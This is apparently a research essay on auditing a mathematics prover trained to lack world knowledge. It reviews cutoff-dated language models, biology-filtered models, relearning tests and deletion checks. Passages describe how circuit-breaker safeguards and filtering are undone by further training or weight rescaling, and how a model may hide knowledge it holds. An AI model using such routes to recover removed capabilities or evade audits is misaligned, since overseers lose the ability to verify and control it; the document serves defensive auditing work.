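In the first, a prover chooses between rival force laws. The obvious version offers attraction that weakens with distance r as 1/r, 1/r², 1/r³ and so on, and checks whether the prover favours 1/r², Newton's law of gravity. This breaks the rule, because a prover with no knowledge of planets could favour 1/r² for leading to better theorems. Bertrand's theorem, from 1873, shows that among forces that attract towards a centre, only 1/r² and a force proportional to distance, like the pull of a spring, make every bounded orbit close up on itself.

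A fairer version keeps 1/r² throughout and varies the signs. In our world masses attract each other and like charges repel, and in the rival world the reverse holds. Both sets of laws are consistent, and each has one attractive and one repulsive rule, so they differ on the page only in where the minus sign falls. The auditor would state the mass law first in half the problems and the charge law first in the rest, then compare the probabilities the prover assigns to the two sets. The two sets still lead to different theorems, and a mathematician might prefer one set for that reason, so this test needs clean runs for comparison. It also yields at most one bit, because a prover without knowledge of physics will favor the true set half the time. Asking the same question in new symbols would not help much, since a prover with an accidental preference would repeat it. The auditor would need ten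 unrelated facts of this kind to match the 10 bits from a single ranking.

The second design tests for knowledge of people with the lengths of the months: 31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31. The auditor asks for a list of seven 31s, four 30s and one 28 whose sum is 365. All 12!/(7! × 4!) = 3,960 arrangements are correct and have essentially the same proof. If the prover ranked the calendar's arrangement first, its exposure would be about 12 bits. No law of physics fixes the lengths of the months, so knowledge of this order would have to come from people.

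The calendar is more regular than most of the other arrangements, because 31 and 30 alternate for much of the year, and a prover that favours regular patterns might rank it highly for that reason. A stricter comparison uses only lists with the same pattern, which the auditor can make by starting the year in any of the 12 months and reading it forwards or backwards. This gives 24 different lists and lowers the maximum exposure to 4.6 bits, but a general preference for alternation now helps the prover much less. To rank the true list first reliably, the prover would need to favour a year that starts in January and runs forwards.

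## A language model limited to text from before 1913

Several research groups have built language models intended to have no knowledge of events after a chosen date, then tested whether that knowledge was absent. Historians want such models because a modern model is trained on accounts of what happened later and cannot reliably exclude that information from its answers. Economists want them because predicting a market crash isn't evidence of forecasting ability if the model's training text described the crash. Building and testing these models is the closest working example of the audit that a mathematics-only prover would need. The developers decided what knowledge to exclude, filtered the training text, and looked for anything the filtering had missed.

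### A corpus with a cutoff

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Its corpus holds about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, and training made roughly two and a half passes through it. Almost 98 per cent of the text comes from Harvard Library's digitised books. The rest includes British Library books, parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of London trials.

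The filter selected Harvard's volumes by their main catalogue date. Even when the date is correct, a scan of an old book may include a modern library's ownership stamp, a donor's name or a web address, so Luo and colleagues wrote rules to delete these. They also trained a new tokenizer on the corpus to keep out modern vocabulary.

### Testing for later events

To check the result, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. One test measures how much the description of an event surprises the model:

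bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte for events up to the cutoff and 1.604 for later ones, so its typical probability for each successive byte fell from about 0.42 to 0.33. Llama 3.1, a modern model of similar size, showed no such rise in bits per byte around 1913.

The date filter clearly had an effect, but an average like this can't reveal a small leak. If leaked documents made 10 of 1,000 later events as unsurprising as the earlier ones, the average for the later events would fall by less than 0.004 bits per byte.

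In the other test, the model has to explain each event and give its year. Luo and colleagues removed descriptions that contained a year, then kept the 1,744 events that a small version of Google's Gemini could explain and date correctly. Gemini also graded the answers. An answer passes the strict standard if it gives the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed standard doesn't require the year.

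The table compares TypewriterLM with the 13-billion-parameter Talkie-1930 and three smaller models. Models marked "tuned" had instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and answers. Before this stage, a language model only continues text.

| Model | Cutoff | Up to cutoff, strict | Up to cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
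| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930, untuned | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, tuned | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

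TimeCapsuleLLM scores perfectly on events after the cutoff because it recalls none of them, but it also recalls almost nothing about earlier events. As Luo and colleagues point out, the test can measure leakage only in a model that can recall what it was allowed to learn.

The scores on events before the cutoff also give a rough estimate of the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a leak that is present. TypewriterLM with the larger tuning set passed the strict standard on 6.2 per cent of those events and on one of the 1,168 later events. If leaked events were recalled at the same rate, one success would suggest that about 16 had leaked. The true number could well be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in far fewer documents than a famous event from before the cutoff.

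Talkie shows that a model can score zero despite a known leak. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws had clearly leaked into an earlier version with 7 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet it met the strict standard on none of the 1,025 events after 1930. Luo and colleagues did get the right year for the New Deal from Talkie in a previous run, so one answer per question may not be enough.

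The wording of a test also affects the score. Luo and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions about everyday situations in the prose style of about 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. A prover's test problems should likewise use the notation of its training data.

### From an answer to a document

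When asked what year the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, TypewriterLM answered that the country "was proclaimed a republic on November 27, 1918". Luo and colleagues searched the corpus and found a passage about the new republic in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Harvard's main catalogue date is the year of printing for a single book but may be the year the series began for a volume in a series, so later volumes could pass the filter regardless of when they were printed.

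An earlier version of TypewriterLM stated that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation in the United States. Tracing this statement led to a passage in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. A volume that discusses Martin Luther King had entered the corpus dated 1789, the year the series began.

Luo and colleagues are right to call these passages potential sources, because the mineral report dates the declaration to 18 October, whereas the model gave 27 November. The model may have garbled the date or learned about the republic from another text. A text search finds documents the model could have learned a fact from, but it doesn't prove which of them it did learn from. The researchers have not yet found a source for a third leaked answer, which correctly dated the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919.

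Even so, two surprising answers exposed a fault that could affect every long-running series in the collection. Deleting the two volumes would have stopped those answers but left the fault in place. The proper fix is to date each volume, and Luo and colleagues plan a finer filter that accounts for such details.

Levine and colleagues describe other sources of leaks, such as modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They filtered Talkie's corpus with a classifier they built to detect anachronistic phrases, but some leaks survived. They also found that modern AI systems transcribe scanned pages more accurately than older software but tend to insert modern facts. Developers of a prover could cause a similar leak by asking a language model to strip the names from a formal library, since the model might add some of its own knowledge.

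### Auditing the text before training

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives a more detailed account of cleaning a corpus. The corpus contains about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918, and the largest model trained on it has 349 million parameters. Kocur found the catalogue dates unreliable and so searched the documents themselves for modern words, publishers' marks and later years.

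Many apparent anachronisms had ordinary explanations. Stalin appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, a loan made in 1908 ran until 1968, and a scanning error had turned the year 1289 into 1989. Kocur therefore excluded documents immediately only if they contained strong signs of later origin, such as "gestapo" or an ISBN. Weaker signs led to exclusion only when they occurred with modern spelling. The audit removed 3,733 documents, including 418 duplicates, and reduced the number of documents containing "hitler" from 331 to 0.

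That zero is little evidence about what else remained, because the filter had searched for the same word. After training, Kocur read the catalogue records of the 2,714 documents from a library of transcribed literature and found 90 that were certainly too late for the corpus. All were translations, which had been included because the library classifies a text by the period of the original work. They make up 0.04 per cent of the corpus, and counting every doubtful case from that library raises the figure to 0.38 per cent.

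Kocur also tested the largest model on 14 later words that the filter did not use, including the Polish words for penicillin, helicopter and supermarket. Its loss on them was 3.997 bits per byte, compared with 3.947 on later words from the filter and 0.886 on words of the period. The model was therefore just as unfamiliar with words that nobody had deliberately removed. The 14 words served the same purpose as tests held in reserve for a prover.

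A low score on this measure doesn't always indicate knowledge. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. A forbidden definition made of familiar mathematical parts could mislead an auditor in the same way. The model's free-form answers were easier to interpret. In response to Kocur's prompt about when the Berlin Wall fell, the model gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

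### Leaks that have no date

TypewriterLM may also have absorbed social values from after 1913. Luo and colleagues think these would be difficult to detect because someone would have to draw out particular responses and judge them. A correct answer about Czechoslovakia would reveal a leak because nobody could have given it in 1913, but an argument for women's suffrage could come from a modern writer or a campaigner of 1910. To identify a leak of values, an auditor would have to show that the model produces such views more often, or in a different form, than its permitted sources would explain. The equivalent in a prover is mathematical taste, which an auditor would have to test by comparing provers trained on different selections of theorems.

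### What instruction tuning can bring back

Careful filtering of the main corpus achieves little if later training puts the excluded knowledge back. Instruction tuning risks doing this because most collections of requests and answers come from modern people or modern language models.

The ChronoGPT models have yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) turned them into assistants using about 425,000 modern examples, about 67,000 of which GPT-3 had written. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screened the examples and kept only those it classified with certainty as text that someone with no knowledge later than 1999 could have written. Such a screen removes modern facts, but the remaining text is still modern writing.

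The researchers then repeated an earlier leakage test to see whether tuning had added knowledge from after the models' cutoffs. The models had to name the next American president in a list and complete six sentences about major events, such as the 2003 outbreak of SARS. They got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right within their cutoffs, but none right beyond them, including 0 of 76 events. This is stronger evidence against leakage than TypewriterLM's zeros, because these models nearly always recalled events from before their cutoffs. But the test covers only a dozen famous facts and considers only each model's most probable answer. He and colleagues acknowledge that errors in GPT-4.1's screening or in the dates of the original documents could still let later information through.

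Levine and colleagues took Talkie's first training examples of requests and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge Talkie's answers, and trained Talkie to give the kind it preferred. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles", the numbered-list style of web articles. Claude's judgments had given Talkie a modern habit without needing to include any modern facts.

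Under a stricter rule, every word in TypewriterLM's answers must appear in, or derive from, a passage written before the cutoff, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Even so, Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 requests, which people then reviewed, and a language model helped select the answers. Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, uses no modern examples. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write that they pretrained and tuned each model only on text from before its cutoff, but they report no leakage rates there.

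Tuning also makes existing knowledge easier to detect. With the larger tuning set, TypewriterLM's relaxed score on later events rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, or from about five events to about seven, while its score on permitted events more than tripled. The increase on later events may therefore come from leaks already in the main corpus rather than from the tuning set.

A prover needs no training in conversation, but later stages of its training may carry the same risk. For example, Bailey and colleagues use a language model to rate their prover's practice problems. Developers who add such a judge to a prover trained on sanitized data should repeat the whole audit afterwards.

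### Forbidden facts for a prover

A model trained only on text from before 1913 should not know about events in 1918, so an auditor can write many test questions with little dispute over which ones are valid. Formal mathematics has no similar cutoff, because a prover may prove a theorem published yesterday without having read it. The closest equivalents to dated events are arbitrary human choices attached to the mathematics. None of the following tests appears to have been tried.

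File metadata are the simplest case. Most files in Mathlib begin with a comment that gives a year and the authors' names. A cleaning program should delete these comments, which are the counterpart of Harvard's ownership stamps. The year can mislead, as the date of a series can, because it is usually the year somebody created the file, and others may add theorems for years without changing it. Developers who want the library as it stood on a certain date should use its change history, which dates every edit.

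That record also contains something close to dated events, since contributors often rename theorems and no axiom determines the new name. Developers could train a prover on the library as it stood before a set of renamings, then test whether it ranks the real new names above decoys that follow the same naming rules. This prover would have to see names, so it could not be the final sanitized one. It would be a trial run to check whether the data pipeline excludes what it should.

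An auditor could use names that honour people to test a prover's knowledge of human history. Mathlib's `IsNoetherian` and `IsArtinian` are named after Emmy Noether and Emil Artin. Roughly, `IsNoetherian` rules out chains of objects that go up forever, and `IsArtinian` rules out chains that go down forever. For ordered sets, the two conditions are mirror images, so only history determines which mathematician goes with which. The auditor could swap the two names in half the problems, as in the test with `add` and `mul`, but would need many such pairs.

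Definitions added for physics or engineering are harder to use. Mathlib includes the CHSH inequality, which physicists use in experiments on quantum entanglement. The inequality contains four products, and Mathlib puts a minus sign on the last one, but relabelling the quantities can move the sign to any of the four. If developers try to remove the inequality from a prover's training data and the prover still puts the minus sign last, it may have seen a leaked copy, or it may have learned to write positive terms first. Developers who want to remove all such definitions must first decide what counts as physics, and they face a similar problem when they filter biology out of a language model's training text.

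The test also needs items known to be in the prover's training data, like the events before the language model's cutoff. Some permitted files will contain long arbitrary numbers, such as the constants in a particular proof. The auditor could count how often each number occurs in the training data and rank it among decoys, as in the test with the proton's mass. If the prover recognises numbers that occur fifty times but not those that occur once, the test would probably also miss a physical constant that leaked only once.

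### Tracing a leak in formal data

If a supposedly clean prover ranked the proton's mass ratio first among the 1,024 candidates, the auditor would start by searching the training data for its digits, then for the same quantity in other forms, such as a binary number, a fraction or a value with fewer digits. If the number turned up in a file of physical constants, the auditor would need to find out why the filter accepted the file. The filter may have read only comments and theorem names, while the constants were inside a proof. In that case, the auditor would also need to check every other file with numbers in its proofs. After the repair, the developers should retrain the prover and test it with constants they had held in reserve.

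Some findings don't give the auditor specific text to search for. If the prover prefers the correct names for Noether's and Artin's conditions, for example, the source could be any file that hints at the connection. The auditor could then retrain the prover without half of the suspect files. If the preference disappears, the source is in the removed half, and otherwise it is in the half that stayed. Ten rounds of this narrow 1,024 files to one. For a prover that takes as little compute to train as Minimo, one run per round would take 80 to 160 processor-hours in total. In practice, each round needs several runs to separate the effect of the files from chance. The search can also fail if two files leak the same fact, because removing either one leaves the other.

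A prover that generates its own problems has few documents to trace. A positive result might come from the names in an axiom file, the program that rewards interesting conjectures, or a time limit on the search. The developers can trace the result to its source only if they recorded the origin of each training example when they made it, including the program version, random seed and machine. If a language model translated a problem from English, the record should also include the original text and the model's name.

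## Language models trained on filtered biology data

When a language model trained on text filtered of hazardous biology can't answer a question about it, the model may never have learned the answer, or it may have learned it and be unable to produce it. The same doubt arises when a history model can't answer a question about 1918. To find out which is true, researchers train the finished biology-filtered model on new text and watch how quickly the missing knowledge appears. A model that was suppressing the knowledge should recover it faster than one that has to learn it from the new text.

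### Filter strength and remaining knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the final 50 billion included more scientific papers and question-and-answer material. To filter the data, they used another language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on sensitive topics. A strict filter discarded every document with at least two of the terms. A looser filter passed those documents to a classifier and discarded only the ones the classifier flagged.

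The strict filter removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the first stage. In the final stage, it removed 9.36 per cent and the looser filter removed 4.96 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology facts used as a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They set aside 405 of its 1,273 questions because three other language models had answered them correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which they presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model gave them. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions. The last column shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

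| First-stage filter | Final-stage filter | Options shown | Options scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Strict | Looser | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Looser | Looser | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Looser | Strict | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Every filter lowered the hazard scores and none clearly harmed general ability. The table doesn't show which filter works best, because with 868 questions each score in the third column has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. The filtered models' scores of about 35 per cent with the options shown may come partly from test-taking tricks, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full test.

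Protein models show the effect of filter strength more clearly, and like a prover, they learn from sequences of symbols without any natural language. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters using increasingly broad data filters. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11 per cent of the data and raised the models' loss on viral proteins by about 0.15 bits per symbol. The broadest removed 4.8 per cent, or 42 times as much, and raised the loss by about 0.23 bits. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

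Models can also learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. They then trained models with medical text removed, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. An unfiltered model could match the medical performance of their largest document-filtered model with about 1/30 of the computation, and that of the token-filtered model with about 1/7,000. Developers who sanitize a formal library should therefore search inside each file, as well as deciding which files to keep. They also have to identify the text to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at scale as a critical difficulty for filtering.

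### Poor answers without ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered one that they had safeguarded after pretraining with circuit breaking. This method trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes hazardous text. When the hazard test showed the answer options, this model scored lower than the filtered models. An auditor who looked only at answers would have concluded that it had the least hazardous knowledge, although it had been trained on all the text that the filters removed.

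Unfamiliarity with the test format can also lower a score. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues trained two models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with terms on the blocklist. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.55 to 45.62 per cent, and a filtered model's rose from 33.87 to 35.83 per cent. The gap stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format alone did not explain the filtered model's lower score.

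The most useful comparison was further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. These articles don't teach the hazardous facts, so a large recovery in hazard scores would suggest that the model already had them. The score of the model with circuit breaking recovered quickly, while the filtered models' scores did not improve.

Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered 3-billion-parameter protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the measured effects rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so some of the filtered model's improvement may come from general skill. For a prover, the equivalent would be extra training on ordinary theorems, followed by the tests for world knowledge.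 An auditor should give a comparison model the same extra training before treating an improvement as recovered knowledge.

### How long the absence lasts

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models the missing subject by training them on 24,453 relevant papers. This training covered the collection twice, taking about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same figures as the amount of training it can take to restore the lost performance. The 305 million tokens are still less than 0.1 per cent of the text originally used to train the models.

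The 2026 work also found that filtering leaves a real gap that grows with model size, but its results differ on how much harder filtering is to undo than later safeguards. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had undergone unlearning, further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens of medical text than the token-filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one, but only 1.5 times fewer than the document-filtered model. The curves showed the difference more clearly, with the unlearned model's errors falling steeply almost at once, despite starting far higher, while the filtered models improved gradually.

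Training the protein models on the removed families restored the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens at every model size, and the computing time cost less than 80 US dollars even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that they needed a smaller share. The two shares are hard to compare because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text. An audit of a prover applies only to the version the auditor tested, since later training on files that mention the world could cheaply give the prover the knowledge it lacked.

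### Using a fact the model never learned

A model that lacks a fact can still use it well if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI system write 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on these when the prompt included the abstract. The models with circuit breaking resisted answering even then, but all of the safeguards failed when the researchers combined the abstract with further training.

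An ignorant prover would presumably behave like the filtered models. If a user gave it formal statements about its hardware or operators, it could reason from them immediately, because filtering removes facts but not the ability to reason. Its safety would therefore depend on the information in its problems as well as in its training data.

The result also makes it harder to interpret the control that Tian and colleagues used for office agents, in which the tester supplies the missing fact. If a prover still fails when the fact is among its premises, it may be suppressing the subject rather than lacking the skill.

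Filtered models can also distinguish text about the removed subject from other text, even though they contain little knowledge of that subject. Rathi and Radford found that linear probes on their filtered models distinguished medical from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered ones, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, a probe could separate statements about physics from ordinary theorems in a clean prover.

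### Learning speed can mislead

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that slow learning does not prove a model is ignorant, even if ignorance makes models slow to learn. Some weights in a language model affect its output only through their products. Suppose the output depends on a × b, and an auditor changes a = 1 and b = 1 to a = 8 and b = ⅛, which leaves the output the same. Ordinary gradient descent moves the product in proportion to a² + b², which rises from 2 to about 64, so the model now learns about 32 times faster in this respect without having gained any knowledge.

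Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to two of the models from *Deep Ignorance* and trained them for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model scored 60.0 per cent on held-out questions and the strictly filtered model 45.3 per cent. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score to 54.0 per cent. A different rescaling lowered the unfiltered model's score to 42.7 per cent, so the model originally trained on the hazardous text now appeared harder to train than the filtered one.

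They conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artifact of how the models stored their weights. Their experiment is too small to establish this, since it used three seeds per condition and far fewer than 10,000 steps. Rescaling also doesn't change a model's answers before further training, so it can't explain why the filtered models scored near chance on the version without visible options. But the experiment does show that two models may learn at different speeds for reasons unrelated to what they know.

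Glarou and Jaggi (2026) give another reason for caution in *DETER*. They filtered medical text out of a model's pretraining data and added training steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model at one billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that was only filtered. Both had the same filtering, so missing text doesn't explain the difference. A prover could likewise be slow to learn about the world because something in its training made such learning difficult.

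### True and false constants

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by comparing how quickly the same prover learns two sets of facts. Rescaling the prover's weights should affect both learning speeds similarly. None of the following designs appears to have been tried on a prover.

The auditor chooses 100 physical constants with at least nine known digits and, for each one, makes a false number with the same first four digits, matched as in the probing test with the speed of light. One copy of the prover trains on the true numbers and another on the false ones, in otherwise identical formal statements. Each statement supplies the first four digits, and the copy has to learn the next five.

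The measure is the number of training steps the copy needs to assign an average probability of 50 per cent to the correct endings for its set. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used a similar measure on speech models that had lost their first language. The researchers checked accuracy every 100 steps and estimated when it crossed a fixed threshold.

Some evidence suggests that hidden knowledge speeds up this kind of learning. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a language model learned to match medical terms to their database identifiers, and it learned pairings sooner when it already had more hidden knowledge of them. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares models whose training histories were matched except for whether they had ever stated a particular fact. Earlier exposure to the fact made relearning faster, although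 the advantage was uncertain in some comparisons. Earlier exposure to a wrong answer made relearning slower. A prover that knew the true constants might therefore learn the true set faster and have more trouble with the false one.

The auditor should use separate copies because false facts can have side effects. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology documents into the final stage of training, hoping to make their filtered models even less capable. Instead, the documents often raised the models' hazard scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit clues in the test.

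### When the truth is easier to learn

The true constants may also be easier to learn because they are more regular. The charge of the electron in coulombs has the same digits as the electronvolt in joules, 1.602176634, so a network that has learned one can predict the other. If the auditor generates the false numbers independently, the false set will lack this repetition.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found a similar effect in models that began with no knowledge. The models trained on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct answer and once with an error. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0 per cent of the probability to the correct answers, where 50 per cent means no preference. When the errors in the main experiment followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8 per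 cent. The preference therefore came from the structure of the errors, and smaller models did not show it.

The auditor should make the false set as regular as possible, for example by giving two constants the same false ending whenever their true endings match. The auditor can then test an untrained network to measure how much regularity remains. This network has not been trained on physics, so if it does better on the true set, the advantage must come from the numbers themselves. The results in this table are hypothetical.

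| Model | Steps for true set | Steps for false set | True steps ÷ false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover under test | 300 | 500 | 0.60 |
| Untrained network | 900 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Clean prover | 400 | 500 | 0.80 |

The prover under test needs 40 per cent fewer steps for the true constants. The untrained network needs 10 per cent fewer, so part of the difference comes from regularity. Adjusting for that leaves a reduction of one third (0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 0.67). Some of this may come from mathematical skill, because a trained prover can notice patterns that an untrained network misses, such as one constant being a simple multiple of another. A clean prover has the same skill and needs 20 per cent fewer steps, so comparing with it leaves a reduction of 25 per cent (0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75). That remaining reduction would be evidence of a leak if it were larger than the usual variation between seeds.

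To measure how much luck in choosing the false numbers matters, the auditor can make 19 false sets and train a fresh copy on each. If neither prior knowledge nor regularity affects the result, the true set has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, as in the ranking of constants.

### Bringing out facts during training

Learning speed doesn't distinguish very well between bringing out old knowledge and teaching new facts. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score. They measure the information a model gains in training partly by adding up how much each new example surprises it:

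total surprise = −log₂ p₀(y₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ)

Here y₁ is the first correct answer, and p₀(y₁) is the probability the model gives it before any further training. The model then trains on that example before predicting the next answer. Each term measures how improbable an answer is under the model when the model has not yet seen it in this training.

This is useful for the constants, because learning one constant shouldn't help a prover that doesn't know them with an unrelated one. If it has to guess five digits at random, each ending takes log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, to encode, and 100 endings take about 1,660 bits. Now suppose, again hypothetically, that a prover has memorised the constants but doesn't normally produce them in statements of this form. The first 20 examples still take 16.6 bits each, but the prover learns from them what kind of number belongs there.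 If the other 80 then take only 6 bits each, the total is about 812 bits. The reduction comes from constants that had not yet appeared in the test, so the prover could not have learned them from it.

Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the format of a task also causes an early drop in surprise. The false set has the same format, so it should produce that drop too, and the auditor should look for a further drop that occurs only with the true constants. Regularities such as repeated endings could still cause a further drop, so the auditor should also run this test on the untrained network and the clean prover.

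## Comparing runs with and without a known leak: the deleted year of market data

Several of the earlier tests, including the comparison of learning speeds, needed a clean prover. A score on a test for world knowledge means little by itself, because mathematical skill can raise it, an insensitive test can keep it low, and it varies by chance between training runs. An auditor can measure these effects by training some provers with a leak and others without it. Nobody appears to have done this with a prover, but *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) did it thousands of times with models that forecast the stock market.

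### Deleting a year

Investment firms license much of their data and may have to stop using it when a licence expires, but deleting the files doesn't remove what their models have already learned from them. Ye's models use 64 days of a stock's history to predict how much its price will fluctuate over the next five days. For each comparison, Ye trained one model on five years of data and then retrained it without one of those years, using the same architecture, settings and seed. The full model corresponds to a leaky prover and the retrained model to a clean one.

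The study covered five architectures, four training periods, five deleted years in each period, and three definitions of what deletion includes, which makes 300 combinations. In another 20, Ye removed randomly chosen data instead of a particular year. With ten seeds for each combination, Ye had 3,200 pairs of models.

The test statistic is the model's loss on the deleted year, which should be higher if the model never trained on it. Ye measures how well the loss separates the two groups of ten models with

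d′ = (mean loss of retrained models − mean loss of full models) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much the models within a group differ. Suppose the full models average a loss of 0.60, the retrained models average 0.66, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.02. Then d′ is 3. If the losses in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an auditor can convert d′ into the chance of recognising a single model that saw the data. The threshold in this table wrongly flags 5 per cent of models that did not see the data.

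| d′ | Chance of detecting a model that saw the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99% |

Under Ye's main definition of deletion, d′ ranged from −0.4 to 14.0 across 100 combinations and was below 2 in 17 per cent of them. It was generally high where the full models had memorised a lot, which for every architecture was the crisis year 2020. Volatility was 38 per cent that year, compared with 24 per cent in 2022 and 7 to 16 per cent in the other years. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen data barely changed the loss on the removed data, so the quantity of missing data does not explain the 2020 result.

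For some of the quieter years, the losses of the full and retrained models overlapped so much that they hardly distinguished the two. Ye knew the deletion had succeeded because the retrained models were never trained on the data. An outside auditor who saw only the overlap could not have told a successful deletion from a failed one.

The retrained models could also predict a good deal about the deleted year. In one case, a retrained model's ranking of stocks by volatility in 2020 had a correlation of 0.51 with the true ranking, compared with 0.55 for the full model. Most of the full model's skill on 2020 came from patterns in other years. A clean prover may likewise do better than chance on a test for world knowledge because of the mathematics it has learned. The auditor should therefore compare a suspect prover's score with those of clean runs rather than with chance.

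### From a whole year to a single window

Ye also tested whether the models could be told apart on a single window, meaning one stock's 64-day history and the five days that follow. For each deleted window, Ye recorded whether the full model predicted better than its retrained partner. The median across the combinations was only just above the 50 per cent expected by chance, and the highest was 69 per cent.

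A small difference on each window can become clear over a year. If the full model's advantage follows a bell curve across windows, winning 69 per cent of them corresponds to an average advantage of about half a standard deviation. The average over 100 independent windows has a standard deviation one tenth as large, so the same advantage is then about five standard deviations.

However, Ye's windows were far from independent, because each date contributes about 480 stocks that react to the same market, and the windows for neighbouring dates overlap. Treating them all as independent inflated the test statistic by a median factor of 1.9. An auditor can reduce the variation between seeds only by training more models, not by adding windows from the same ones.

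An average over 200 physical constants would have the same weakness. Constants from the same file tend to leak together, so 200 of them may provide much less evidence than 200 independent facts.

### Testing the test

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, propose that a score must give the right answer for a model with a known history before anyone uses it to judge other models. They gave two small language models further training on 1,000 records, then repeated the training without 200 of them. For the retrained models, a valid score should not distinguish those 200 records from others left out of the further training.

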